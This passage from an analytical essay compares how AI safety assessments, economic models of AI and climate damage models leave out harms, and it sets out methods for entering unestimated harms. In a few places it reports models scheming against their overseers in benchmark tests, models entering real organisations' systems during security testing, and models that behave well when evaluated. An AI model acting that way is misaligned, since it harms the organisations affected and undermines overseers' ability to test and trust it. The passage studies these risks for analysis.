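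A category with many benchmarks can still have shallow coverage. Nine benchmarks deal with groups of agents, more than for any other risk, but all nine use isolated test environments and give the agents limited tools. Of all 40 benchmarks, only five run agents with real tools in a software container or on live systems. An agent may look safe in a restricted test because it never had the means to do harm.

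The researchers also tested 12 models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk. They found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models consistently. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Four benchmarks are too few to settle the matter, but the result does not support the hope that a pass in one category implies safety in the others. A verdict based on a few categories is reassuring about the rest only if that hope is justified.

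### Model cards and recorded harms

Developers also publish model cards, which are usually much shorter than the system cards of the largest companies. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the site's template unchanged. About 2 per cent of all the cards described an actual risk.

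The researchers then compared the risks in the cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
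| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The clearest mismatch is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of the incidents. Developers probably find such harms hard to predict because they depend on what other people do with a model. When developers did mention them, the entries were sometimes too vague to act on. One card for a video-generation model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", without describing how a fraudster might use them.

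These percentages compare shares, so they do not measure how many cards omitted malicious use. The developers' column also includes duplicates, so a single risk section that many people copied can strongly affect its percentages. The comparison mainly covers ordinary shared models, and its results may not hold for system cards from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Incident records also have gaps. Journalists report a deepfake scam more readily than a slow loss of jobs or skills. In a repository of 967 risks identified by researchers, Rao and colleagues found that 18 per cent were social, economic or environmental, compared with 4 per cent of incidents. A harm that has never happened, such as an attack with a weapon designed by AI, will not appear among the incidents. Incident records are therefore a good check for common harms that an assessor has overlooked, but an assessor cannot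 use them to justify leaving out an unprecedented one.

### A worked example

The coverage inventory used for climate models also works for a system card. The assessor takes a list of risks compiled outside the company and marks each one as assessed, mentioned or absent. A risk counts as assessed only if the result of its assessment could change the verdict.

The table applies the first step to the verdict on Claude Opus 4.8, using risks from the EU Code as Prandi and colleagues describe it.

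| Risk | Place in the May 2026 verdict |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Assessed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not named |
| Automated AI research | Assessed |
| Misalignment with human intentions | Assessed, for high-stakes cases |
| Evading oversight, self-replication | Possibly assessed under misalignment |
| Cyberattacks | Not named |
| Harmful manipulation | Not named |

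"Not named" describes only the verdict, and Anthropic reports a wide variety of evaluations in the card as a whole. The assessor next searches the other sections for each of these risks, marking a risk as mentioned if they contain a test or safeguard for it and as absent if they contain nothing. The row on evading oversight needs a similar search, because a reader cannot tell from the heading "misalignment" which behaviours the company tested.

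Cyberattacks show why the middle grade is useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes safeguards that stop Fable from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A company can therefore take precautions against a risk whether or not that risk counts towards its main verdict, but only a risk inside the framework has a capability threshold.

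OpenAI sets such a threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI writes that it strengthened its protections in response. Readers comparing verdicts from OpenAI and Anthropic should first check that both cover the same risks.

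An assessor should also date the inventory and repeat it when the product changes. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card on 29 September, almost four weeks after release, to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously has opportunities for harm that a chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model. The EU Code calls such features of a product and its setting "affordances", and Prandi and colleagues did not include them in their count of test questions.

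### The case for a narrow scope

Developers have reasons to keep their lists of risks short. OpenAI and Meta have published criteria for including a risk, which Stelling and colleagues summarise as plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Testing takes time and skilled people, so covering dozens of categories could weaken the tests for the worst dangers. A threshold for a risk that nobody can measure might never trigger safeguards, or might trigger them arbitrarily.

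Severity is a reasonable basis for deciding which risks should be able to stop a release. Courts, regulators and ordinary product policies can deal with many lesser harms after they occur, but not with a pandemic. Problems arise when a company or its readers treat a finding about catastrophes as a finding about safety in general. A single fraud would rarely be severe enough to meet the test, yet millions of small frauds could add up to a large loss. Requiring a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable also tends to exclude slow social changes, which incident records are most likely to miss.

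"Net new" risk is the risk a model adds to that from tools people already have. Measuring only this added risk makes sense for a single release considered alone. But suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and each estimates how much harm its own model adds. Because people could use the other nine instead, each company can reasonably answer "almost none", and every assessment leaves out the harm done with all ten. Stelling and colleagues make a related point, that developers who measure risk relative to their competitors could weaken standards together.

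Of the criteria, measurability is the most doubtful reason to leave a risk off a list, because it depends on the state of research, which can change quickly. All six of the agent benchmarks on autonomy and control date from 2025 or 2026. A risk that was hard to measure when a developer wrote its framework may have a usable test a year later, but if the framework does not mention the risk, nobody has a reason to return to it.

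Cohere argued most explicitly for excluding risks because the research is immature. It left out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because studies of how likely these risks are to cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This argument has some support. Only one of the six autonomy benchmarks had passed peer review by early 2026, and all six use isolated test environments. In one of them, removing a single tool reduced the rate at which models schemed against their overseers from 59 to 3 per cent, so its results are a weak basis for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

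Cohere's argument justifies a wide range of uncertainty, though, rather than an implicit zero. If a developer believes its models are too weak to replicate themselves, it can assess the risk by testing them and publishing the result. If it has no suitable test, it can list the risk as unassessed and explain why. Either would take little testing time and inform readers better than leaving the risk out.

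California's SB 53 may discourage this kind of candour, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives developers some reason to promise less. The EU's Code works against that incentive by setting out risks that a developer's framework should address.

### Harm during testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models undergoing security tests had entered the systems of real organisations. Most lists of AI risks already included cyberattacks, but they didn't include testing as a setting where attacks could happen, because they sort harms by type and are mostly based on the assumption that harm begins after release.

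The EU list of 22 capabilities and propensities does not include testing as a source of harm, and neither do the ten categories in the matrix of agent benchmarks. One of those categories includes models that behave well under evaluation and pursue other aims once in use, but in the incidents the harm occurred during the evaluation itself. An assessor who looked only at what a model might do after release would have counted the harm from testing as zero.

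The repository of 967 risks offers a partial remedy. It also sorts risks by cause, and its scheme for doing so, adapted from one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes harm before deployment from harm after it. An assessor can add that distinction to an inventory by giving each type of harm separate columns for training, testing, internal use and public release. The entry for a cyberattack during testing would then be visibly blank until somebody filled it in.

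More realistic testing could make that entry more important. Li and colleagues found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour, which is a good reason to test with real tools and live systems more often. But an agent with real tools can do actual damage if the isolation fails, so the assessment should include the possible harm from a test before the test begins.

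## Economic models of AI, and how the gaps compare across fields

Safety frameworks and system cards assess one AI model at a time. Economists usually study AI as a whole and ask how much it will raise output, or whether the gains are worth the danger. Their economic models differ greatly in which harms they include. Some have no term for harm, one well-known paper puts a value on harmful uses of AI, and a few models include the chance that AI kills everyone.

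### Growth with no term for harm

*GATE* (2025), which the research institute Epoch AI describes as an integrated assessment model, is built from modules, like the climate models. One module converts investment in chips and research into computing power. Another converts computing power into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The last converts automation into output, part of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest to maximise the present value of consumption for a single household that represents everybody.

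In this set-up a harm counts only if it reduces total consumption, so a fraud that moves money from one person to another doesn't count. Epoch models two extremes for workers whose jobs AI takes over, who either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. Even in the second case, only the lost output counts, because the representative household has no poorer members. The model also includes the heat that vast amounts of computing would release, but as a limit on growth.

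One of the model's two optional settings covers research that benefits people other than those who pay for it. With this setting on, the planner invests too little in AI, and the obvious remedy is to invest more. The other setting covers uncertainty about how quickly AI will automate work. The model has no setting for harm to other people, which would push the other way, so anyone who thinks society should invest less in AI because of that harm has to make the case outside the model.

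This scope is reasonable for a growth forecast, but leaving out distress becomes a problem when someone uses the forecast to decide whether faster AI is good for people. The limitations Epoch lists in its introduction include missing data constraints, a simple treatment of work tasks and a thin account of consumer demand. None of these is a harm that AI might do, so a reader who wants to use GATE in a benefit-cost analysis has to list the harms separately.

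Economic harms are the easiest to add to an economic model. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a "stress test" of rapid AI adoption, examines the danger of too little demand. In its model, AI can take over a task once its ability passes a threshold based on human performance, but some tasks may stay out of reach because they need physical skill, social judgement or, by law, a person. A shortage of demand can be measured in the same accounts as output, whereas manipulation or lost privacy would need a new unit or a money value.

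### Harmful products that count as output

GDP records what people spend, so a harmful product can enter a forecast as a gain. The economist Daron Acemoglu addressed this problem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), arguing that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value.

Acemoglu based his estimate of the harm on studies of social media. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, he concluded that revenue from manipulative tasks might raise GDP by 2 per cent while lowering welfare by 0.72 per cent. If that is right, a welfare estimate that left these tasks out, and so counted their harm as zero, would be 0.72 percentage points too high. An estimate that counted their revenue as a benefit would be 2.72 points too high, nearly four times the error.

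The comparison with social media assumes that some people may use a platform only because their friends do, and would be happier if nobody had it. Their spending on it would then be a poor measure of its value to them. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a blog post also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), thought this was far from how people use AI, since many make images and songs with it for enjoyment. He also objected that Acemoglu gave no empirical argument that most new AI products would be harmful.

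The LessWrong essay criticises Acemoglu for quantifying bad new tasks but not good ones. The criticism is fair because the direction of the error depends on both. It applies less to his main productivity forecast, where, by the essay's own account, he left out both gains and losses from new tasks. Both therefore count as zero, and if the gains exceed the losses, the forecast is too low. The 0.72 per cent figure is most useful as an example of how to include such a harm in a model, with social media as a stand-in until somebody measures the effect of AI products directly.

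### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model with only one harm, the extinction of humanity. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. (A journal published the final version in 2024. The numbers here come from the working paper.)

In the simpler of his two models, society chooses T, the number of years for which it uses the AI:

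expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the annual probability that the AI kills everyone, so e^(−δT) is the chance of surviving T years. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g while the AI runs. The function u converts consumption into welfare, N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. Jones gives death a welfare of zero. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors keep their new level of consumption for ever.

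Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra growth exceeds the expected loss of life:

g > δ × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

The value of a little extra consumption is u′(c), which makes v(c) the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. N and ρ have dropped out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally. Society should stop at the level of consumption c* where

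v(c*) = g/δ

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average annual consumption at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, starts at roughly 6. v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the AI raises growth to 10 per cent and the annual risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

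How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (It plays the same role as η in Weitzman's theorem.) Jones calculated the results for risks of 1 and 2 per cent. The other two rows come from applying his equations to smaller risks.

| Annual risk | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total chance of extinction, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total chance of extinction, γ = 2 |
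|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the risk is zero, g/δ is infinite and society never has a reason to stop, but any positive risk creates a stopping point. With γ at 2, an annual risk of one in a thousand limits use to 27 years, and an annual risk of one in a hundred limits it to four and a half years, enough to raise consumption by 57 per cent. If the risk is above about 1.7 per cent a year (10 per cent divided by 6), society should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

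The results for γ = 1 show that including a risk in a model does not by itself lead to cautious recommendations. When the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, the optimal choice is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the optimal choice is to run the AI for 940 years, which raises the total chance of extinction to 61 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent a year for 940 years is not a credible forecast. The absurd result arises because the model lets welfare grow without limit as people get richer. With γ = 2, welfare has a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can compensate for a large chance of extinction.

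The result also depends on the value assigned to life. With γ at 1 and an annual risk of 2 per cent, valuing a year of life at three years' consumption instead of six would change the recommendation from never starting to 20 years of use, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones points out that poorer people place a lower money value on their lives and so would accept bigger gambles for growth, while richer people would refuse them. The model uses an average value, so it doesn't show this disagreement.

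Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the table shouldn't be used to decide how long to run an AI. It is more useful for showing the effect of setting a risk to zero. A growth model with no extinction term leads to the same recommendation as Jones's model with the extinction risk δ set to zero, which is to keep running the AI.

### A missing benefit

Jones's richer model treats extinction as a risk that society takes once, when it adopts the AI. It should adopt if the risk is below a cut-off:

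cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if everyone survives)

In Jones's model, without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. He then varied AI's effects on growth and health. His most extreme case is a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
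|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, raising growth from 10 per cent to infinity increases the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Halving the death rate increases the acceptable risk sixfold, because longer lives and the risk of extinction are both measured in years of life, and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. An analyst who includes extinction but leaves out medicine therefore assigns zero value to a benefit that could matter more than any amount of growth.

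Counting health gains can reverse the recommendation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With γ at 2 and growth at 10 per cent, the 5 per cent figure is just above the cut-off without health gains and far below the cut-off with them. Someone who accepted that figure would reject the AI if health gains were left out and adopt it if they were counted.

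Neither number deserves that much trust. The survey respondents were giving opinions, and they were not estimating the risk in Jones's scenario. Jones assumes, rather than estimates, that the death rate would halve, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether the model includes health gains. When Jones discounted future welfare less, the cut-off for a singularity with γ at 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent without health gains, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With health gains, it rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because future generations would live longer too.

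Leaving out an option can also distort the recommendation. Jones acknowledges that waiting until safety research has reduced the risk may be best, but a choice between adopting and rejecting does not allow for this. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, which summarizes and extends his work, added the option of a pause. Its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that with the corrected code a pause is optimal in some cases.

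### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first tries cautious values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million). Multiplying these gives 0.018, or spending of about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

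His full model gives much higher answers. Its baseline assumes that the danger reaches a critical point in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The last four rows show his results.

| Risk of extinction, before any spending | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 |
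| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

A small positive risk can thus lead to the same decision as a risk of zero. By Jones's equation, the first dollar of spending is worthwhile under the baseline assumptions only if the risk exceeds about 0.24 per cent. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending was zero in a third of the runs, at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent, and 8.1 per cent of GDP on average.

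The value of life matters as much as the risk, because the equation multiplies the two. Halving the value of life to $5 million lowers optimal spending to 8.3 per cent of GDP, the same as halving the risk. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimal amount would fall to 5.9 per cent. The inputs for how well spending reduces the risk are the weakest, because there is no record of extinctions prevented. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he adds that there is little sense that this was the right amount.

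His baseline gives the welfare of future generations a value of zero. He states this assumption rather than leaving it implicit, and shows what happens when he changes it. If he counts as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, optimal spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Readers who care about future people can therefore see which way the baseline errs on this point and by roughly how much.

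Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, defend a similar approach to government policy. They argue that the case for protecting the far future also implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They think standard benefit-cost analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Which disasters count

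Two models that include a catastrophe can still omit different disasters. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that takes over the world's important decisions and pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. They too find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer to do without such AI. As in Jones's model, letting welfare grow without limit can reverse this result.

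Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and they conclude that the total risk is greater than the one they analyse. Jones includes misuse. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Jones considers both an engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. Jones's model therefore needs a probability that covers misuse as well as takeover, which would be too high for Growiec and Prettner's model.

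Neither of Jones's papers has a separate term for a disaster that most people survive, but his method suggests how to add one. He treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same. A 1 per cent annual chance of a pandemic that kills one person in ten would then add 0.1 percentage points to δ. In his simpler model with γ at 1, raising δ from 1 to 1.1 per cent shortens the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to 31.

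Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than this equivalence implies. The method also ignores what survivors lose. Fraud, discrimination and lost privacy rarely kill anyone, so they need separate entries, perhaps like Acemoglu's estimate for manipulation.

### Three fields compared

| | Climate damage models | Economic models of AI | AI safety assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
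| What is added up or judged | The money value of damage | Output, consumption or expected welfare | Whether a model is below set thresholds or has adequate safeguards |
| Who draws up the list of harms | Modellers and agencies, mostly from earlier studies | The authors of each paper | The developer, with some outside requirements such as the EU Code |
| Whether omissions are published | Sometimes in detail, as in EPA's coverage table | Often, as remarks on limitations | Seldom with reasons, according to SaferAI's audit |
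| How a gap acts on the result | The total is too low if the missing effects are harmful on balance | AI looks too good if harms are missing, and too bad if benefits are | The missing risk cannot trigger safeguards |
| What evidence could fill it | Weather, health and economic records; surveys of what people would pay | Labour data and studies of AI products; for extinction, mainly expert judgement | Capability tests, trials with people and incident reports |
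| Who gains from a short list | Businesses that would pay to cut emissions | Anyone who wants faster development, if harms are missing | The developer, through cheaper testing and fewer obstacles to release |

The last row describes incentives and is not evidence that anyone shortened a list on purpose. The incentive is most direct in AI safety, where the company that chooses which risks to list also sells the product. EPA has no comparable commercial interest in carbon dioxide, and an economist who leaves manipulation out of a growth model usually gains little beyond a simpler paper. A developer's short list therefore needs more outside checking, even if the developer has good reasons for keeping it short.

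Economic models of AI and climate models may both produce a figure for consumption or welfare, so an analyst can add a category of harm to either, rerun it and see how the result changes. But climate economists can estimate many of their inputs from decades of data on temperatures, harvests and deaths, while Jones had to invent his risk figures. Running a model of AI with and without a harm shows how much the result depends on the assumption about that harm, but not whether the assumption is right.

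AI safety assessments have no common unit for adding the risk of a biological weapon to the risk that a model evades oversight. Climate modellers can compare deaths from smoke with lost crops because they value both in dollars per tonne. AI developers may not need a common unit, since a single ability above its threshold is enough to require stronger safeguards.

Estimates of harm can also go out of date faster for AI than for climate change. An estimate of smoke deaths can remain useful for years because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever company emits it. AI developers release new models every few months, so a test that fills a gap for one model may reveal little about the next, or about the same model with new tools.

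A developer can also change what it assesses. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can restrict access, retrain the model or delay its release, whereas EPA cannot alter how people respond to heat when it estimates a high number of deaths. Finding a harm missing from a climate model corrects the damage estimate, but finding one missing from an AI assessment before release may prevent the damage itself.

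## Entering a harm that cannot yet be estimated

An assessor who finds a harm with no estimate can avoid counting it as zero in several ways. Break-even analysis needs no estimate of the harm. Bounds need a range, an adder needs a rough idea of how the missing harms compare with the measured ones, and expert elicitation needs people who know enough to make a good guess. A limit, such as a cap on warming, avoids putting a price on the harm.

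### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how large an unquantified benefit would have to be to change the decision:

break-even value = cost of the rule − quantified benefits

If a rule costs $100 million and has $60 million in quantified benefits, its unquantified benefits must be worth at least $40 million for the rule to cover its cost.

Few people can tell whether slightly cleaner air is worth $40 million, so it helps to convert the figure into lives or cases of illness. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the GIVE model, used $10.05 million for the United States. At that value, the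 rule has to prevent about four deaths. If the missing benefit is fewer hospital stays, and avoiding each one is worth $50,000 (an invented figure), the rule has to prevent 800. A doctor may have a useful opinion on whether it would prevent that many.

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a rule must prevent about seven deaths 30 years from now to break even, rather than four today, assuming the value of a life stays the same. For an unlikely disaster, the assessor divides the break-even value by the loss to find how much the rule must lower the disaster's probability. For a $20 billion disaster, the required reduction is 0.2 percentage points.

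The method also works per tonne. If a climate policy costs $200 a tonne and GIVE estimates the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $185, the harms GIVE leaves out would have to add at least $15 for the policy to pass. Lost labour productivity is one of those harms, and EPA's other sector-by-sector model estimates it at $47 for a tonne emitted in 2030. The policy would therefore probably pass, although the two estimates are for different years.

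Break-even analysis works best when the break-even number is extreme. It is easy to believe that a rule could prevent four deaths in a country of 300 million, but not that it could prevent 40,000 in a town of 50,000. For numbers in between, somebody still has to judge what is plausible. The formula also ignores unquantified costs. If the rule has a side effect that does $10 million of harm and was left out, the missing benefits have to reach $50 million instead of $40 million.

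### Bounds

Someone who cannot give a single value for a harm may still be able to give a lowest and a highest credible one. The question is then whether the decision changes between them. For the rule that needs another $40 million:

| Range for the missing benefits | Decision |
|---|---|
| $5 million to $30 million | Reject, since even the highest value is too low |
| $50 million to $200 million | Adopt, since even the lowest value is enough |
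| $5 million to $200 million | Depends on the true value |

A range of $50 million to $200 million is much wider than one of $5 million to $30 million, but either is enough to make the decision. The assessor needs more research only if the range includes $40 million, and that research only has to establish whether the true value is above or below that figure.

A regulator often needs only a lower or an upper bound on an unquantified value. One who knows that the missing benefits are worth at least $50 million doesn't need an upper bound. One who wants to ignore a harm only needs to show that its highest credible value is too small to matter, and nuclear regulators have a formal procedure for doing this.

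### How nuclear analysts handle omissions

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each would happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term completeness uncertainty for uncertainty about risks that the model leaves out. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009, revised 2017) explains how to handle it.

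Some omissions are known. A plant's model may not cover earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. If such a gap could affect a decision, the NRC gives the plant's operator three options:

- Extend the model to cover the missing risk.
- Change the proposal so that the gap no longer matters. An operator whose model leaves out shutdowns can avoid altering any equipment that protects the plant during one.
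- Show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision.

An operator who chooses to show that the risk is small starts with simple reasoning, such as that avalanches don't happen in deserts. If that fails, the operator calculates an upper bound from the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. For example, analysts might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nothing puts it out. If the resulting risk is still negligible, they can leave the fire out of the analysis. Otherwise they can try a more realistic calculation. They may not dismiss a hazard just because the plant meets its design rules, or assume from the start that plant staff would prevent the accident.

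This procedure reverses the usual burden of proof. At a nuclear plant, a known risk that could affect the decision remains under consideration until somebody shows that it is small, whereas a harm in a climate model counts as zero until somebody estimates it.

Upper bounds have weaknesses too. An analyst can't confirm that a bound is high enough, say at the 95th percentile, without making the full estimate the bound was meant to avoid. Harms with heavy tails may have no credible worst case. Pessimistic bounds also distort comparisons. If analysts treat fires pessimistically and pump failures realistically, fires may look like the bigger danger when they are not. The NRC warns decision-makers to watch for this when they add up results.

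No one can bound a risk that nobody has thought of. The NRC relies on safety margins to protect against such risks, and its summary of the guidance adds monitoring, feedback and corrective action. For example, a plant with walls thicker than known accidents require has some protection against unknown ones.

### An adder

An adder is a fixed percentage or sum added to a damage estimate to cover all the harms it leaves out. In 1991, Nordhaus multiplied his measured damage by four to allow for them. In his 2016 version of DICE, he added 25 per cent to the damage function.

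An adder is quick to apply, and anyone who disagrees with the percentage can replace it. But the percentage is usually a guess, and the adder can make an estimate look more complete than it is. A useful test is the earlier comparison, in which Rennert and colleagues got $185 a tonne with GIVE's four categories and only about $152 with the DICE damage function, even with its adder.

If the total rises in proportion to damage, removing the adder from the DICE figure leaves about $122. Nordhaus would have needed an adder of about 52 per cent to match GIVE. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the DICE damage function gave $59 with its adder and the GIVE function gave $80, so matching GIVE would have required an adder of nearly 70 per cent. No single percentage closes the gap at both discount rates, because the two functions spread damage differently over time.

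The comparison shows that an adder for omitted harms doesn't guarantee a high enough total. GIVE attributes $90 a tonne to deaths from heat and cold and $84 to agriculture, and these two categories alone exceed the whole DICE figure. Low estimates of the harms Nordhaus did include could account for the entire difference, so the comparison doesn't prove that 25 per cent was too little for the harms he left out. GIVE is also incomplete, because it still counts lost species, migration and conflict as zero. Rennert and colleagues also tried a damage function based on a different survey of the literature, which gave a total 11 per cent above GIVE's, or about $205.

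A percentage also has the drawback of tying the allowance for missing harms to the estimate of measured ones. Adding 25 per cent to GIVE's $185 allows $46 for everything missing. If new research lowered the agriculture estimate by $80, the allowance would fall to $26, although nobody had learned anything about species or wars. A fixed sum avoids this. Either kind of adder should shrink as researchers quantify the effects it covers, and should be negative if the missing effects are mostly benefits.

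### Asking experts

Expert elicitation replaces one person's guess with the structured judgement of many experts. In a large example, *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020 and, in May 2022, surveyed the 176 researchers who wrote those studies. Sixty-eight answered at least part of the survey, and 48 completed it.

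The survey asked respondents for the average published estimate, their own best estimate with everything considered, and the reasons for the difference. On average, the 48 respondents put the published figure at $60 a tonne and their own at $142. More than four fifths gave a higher figure for their own estimate than for the published average.

| Reason for the difference | Dollars a tonne |
|---|---|
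| Damage functions | +16 |
| Tipping points, in the climate and in damages | +15 |
| Discounting | +13 |
| Income cannot fully replace things such as nature | +13 |
| Lasting damage to economic growth | +8 |
| Extra weight for harm to poor people | +6 |
| Adaptation | −5 |
| Technical progress | −2 |
| Learning more over time | −1 |

(The table leaves out several smaller reasons, most of which raise the figure.)

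The $82 difference therefore includes more than omitted harms. Tipping points and lasting damage to growth, two gaps in most models, account for $23 of it. Other parts, such as discounting and the weight given to poor people, are mostly questions of ethics. The negative entries are valuable because they show that respondents considered reasons the published figures might be too high.

Moore and colleagues also asked respondents whether including each of nine features, such as tipping points, makes an estimate better. They used a random forest, a machine-learning method that sorts data with hundreds of decision trees, to estimate how a study's features affect its result. They then used the trained model to predict the estimates that the literature would contain if studies used the features the respondents favoured and discount rates from an earlier survey of experts. The predicted estimates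 had a mean of $283 a tonne and a median of $185, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $32 to $874. The published estimates had a mean of $132 and a median of $39.

Both methods roughly double the average. This agreement, which Moore and colleagues call striking, is weaker evidence than it looks because the random forest took the preferred features from the same survey. The respondents also greatly underestimated the mean in the literature, putting it at $60 when it was $132. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may judge the proportional correction well even if they misjudge the starting point. That is possible, but the survey doesn't test it.

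Only 27 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and people who think the published figures are wrong may have been more willing to answer. All the respondents had published estimates of the same quantity, so they may share blind spots. Their own best estimates could still allow for a harm that no study has modelled, whereas the random forest reweights existing estimates and so leaves such a harm at zero.

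### A limit in place of a price

A government can also set a limit and stay within it at the lowest cost. It can decide to keep warming below 2 °C, for example, without putting a monetary value on a famine or a lost ice sheet. US aviation rules similarly require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

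Limits suit harms that are severe, irreversible and hard to price, but choosing a limit still involves a judgement about value. If a country must spend $200 to cut the last tonne required to stay below 2 °C, its government is acting as though that tonne does at least $200 of harm. Working out this implied price lets people see what the limit commits them to and compare it with the available estimates.

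A limit also treats everything below it as harmless. A country that aims only to stay below 2 °C of warming has no reason to prefer 1.7 °C to 1.9 °C, although the extra warming would kill people. One solution is to combine a limit to prevent catastrophes with a price on ordinary damage.

The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks are also limits, but they apply to a cause of harm rather than the harm itself. Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, object that a model's abilities are only the source of a risk. The damage also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and what defences they meet. Two abilities that are each below their thresholds may be dangerous together. An aviation-style limit would apply to the expected harm, so it would require the difficult estimate that capability thresholds avoid.

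### The chance that the argument is wrong

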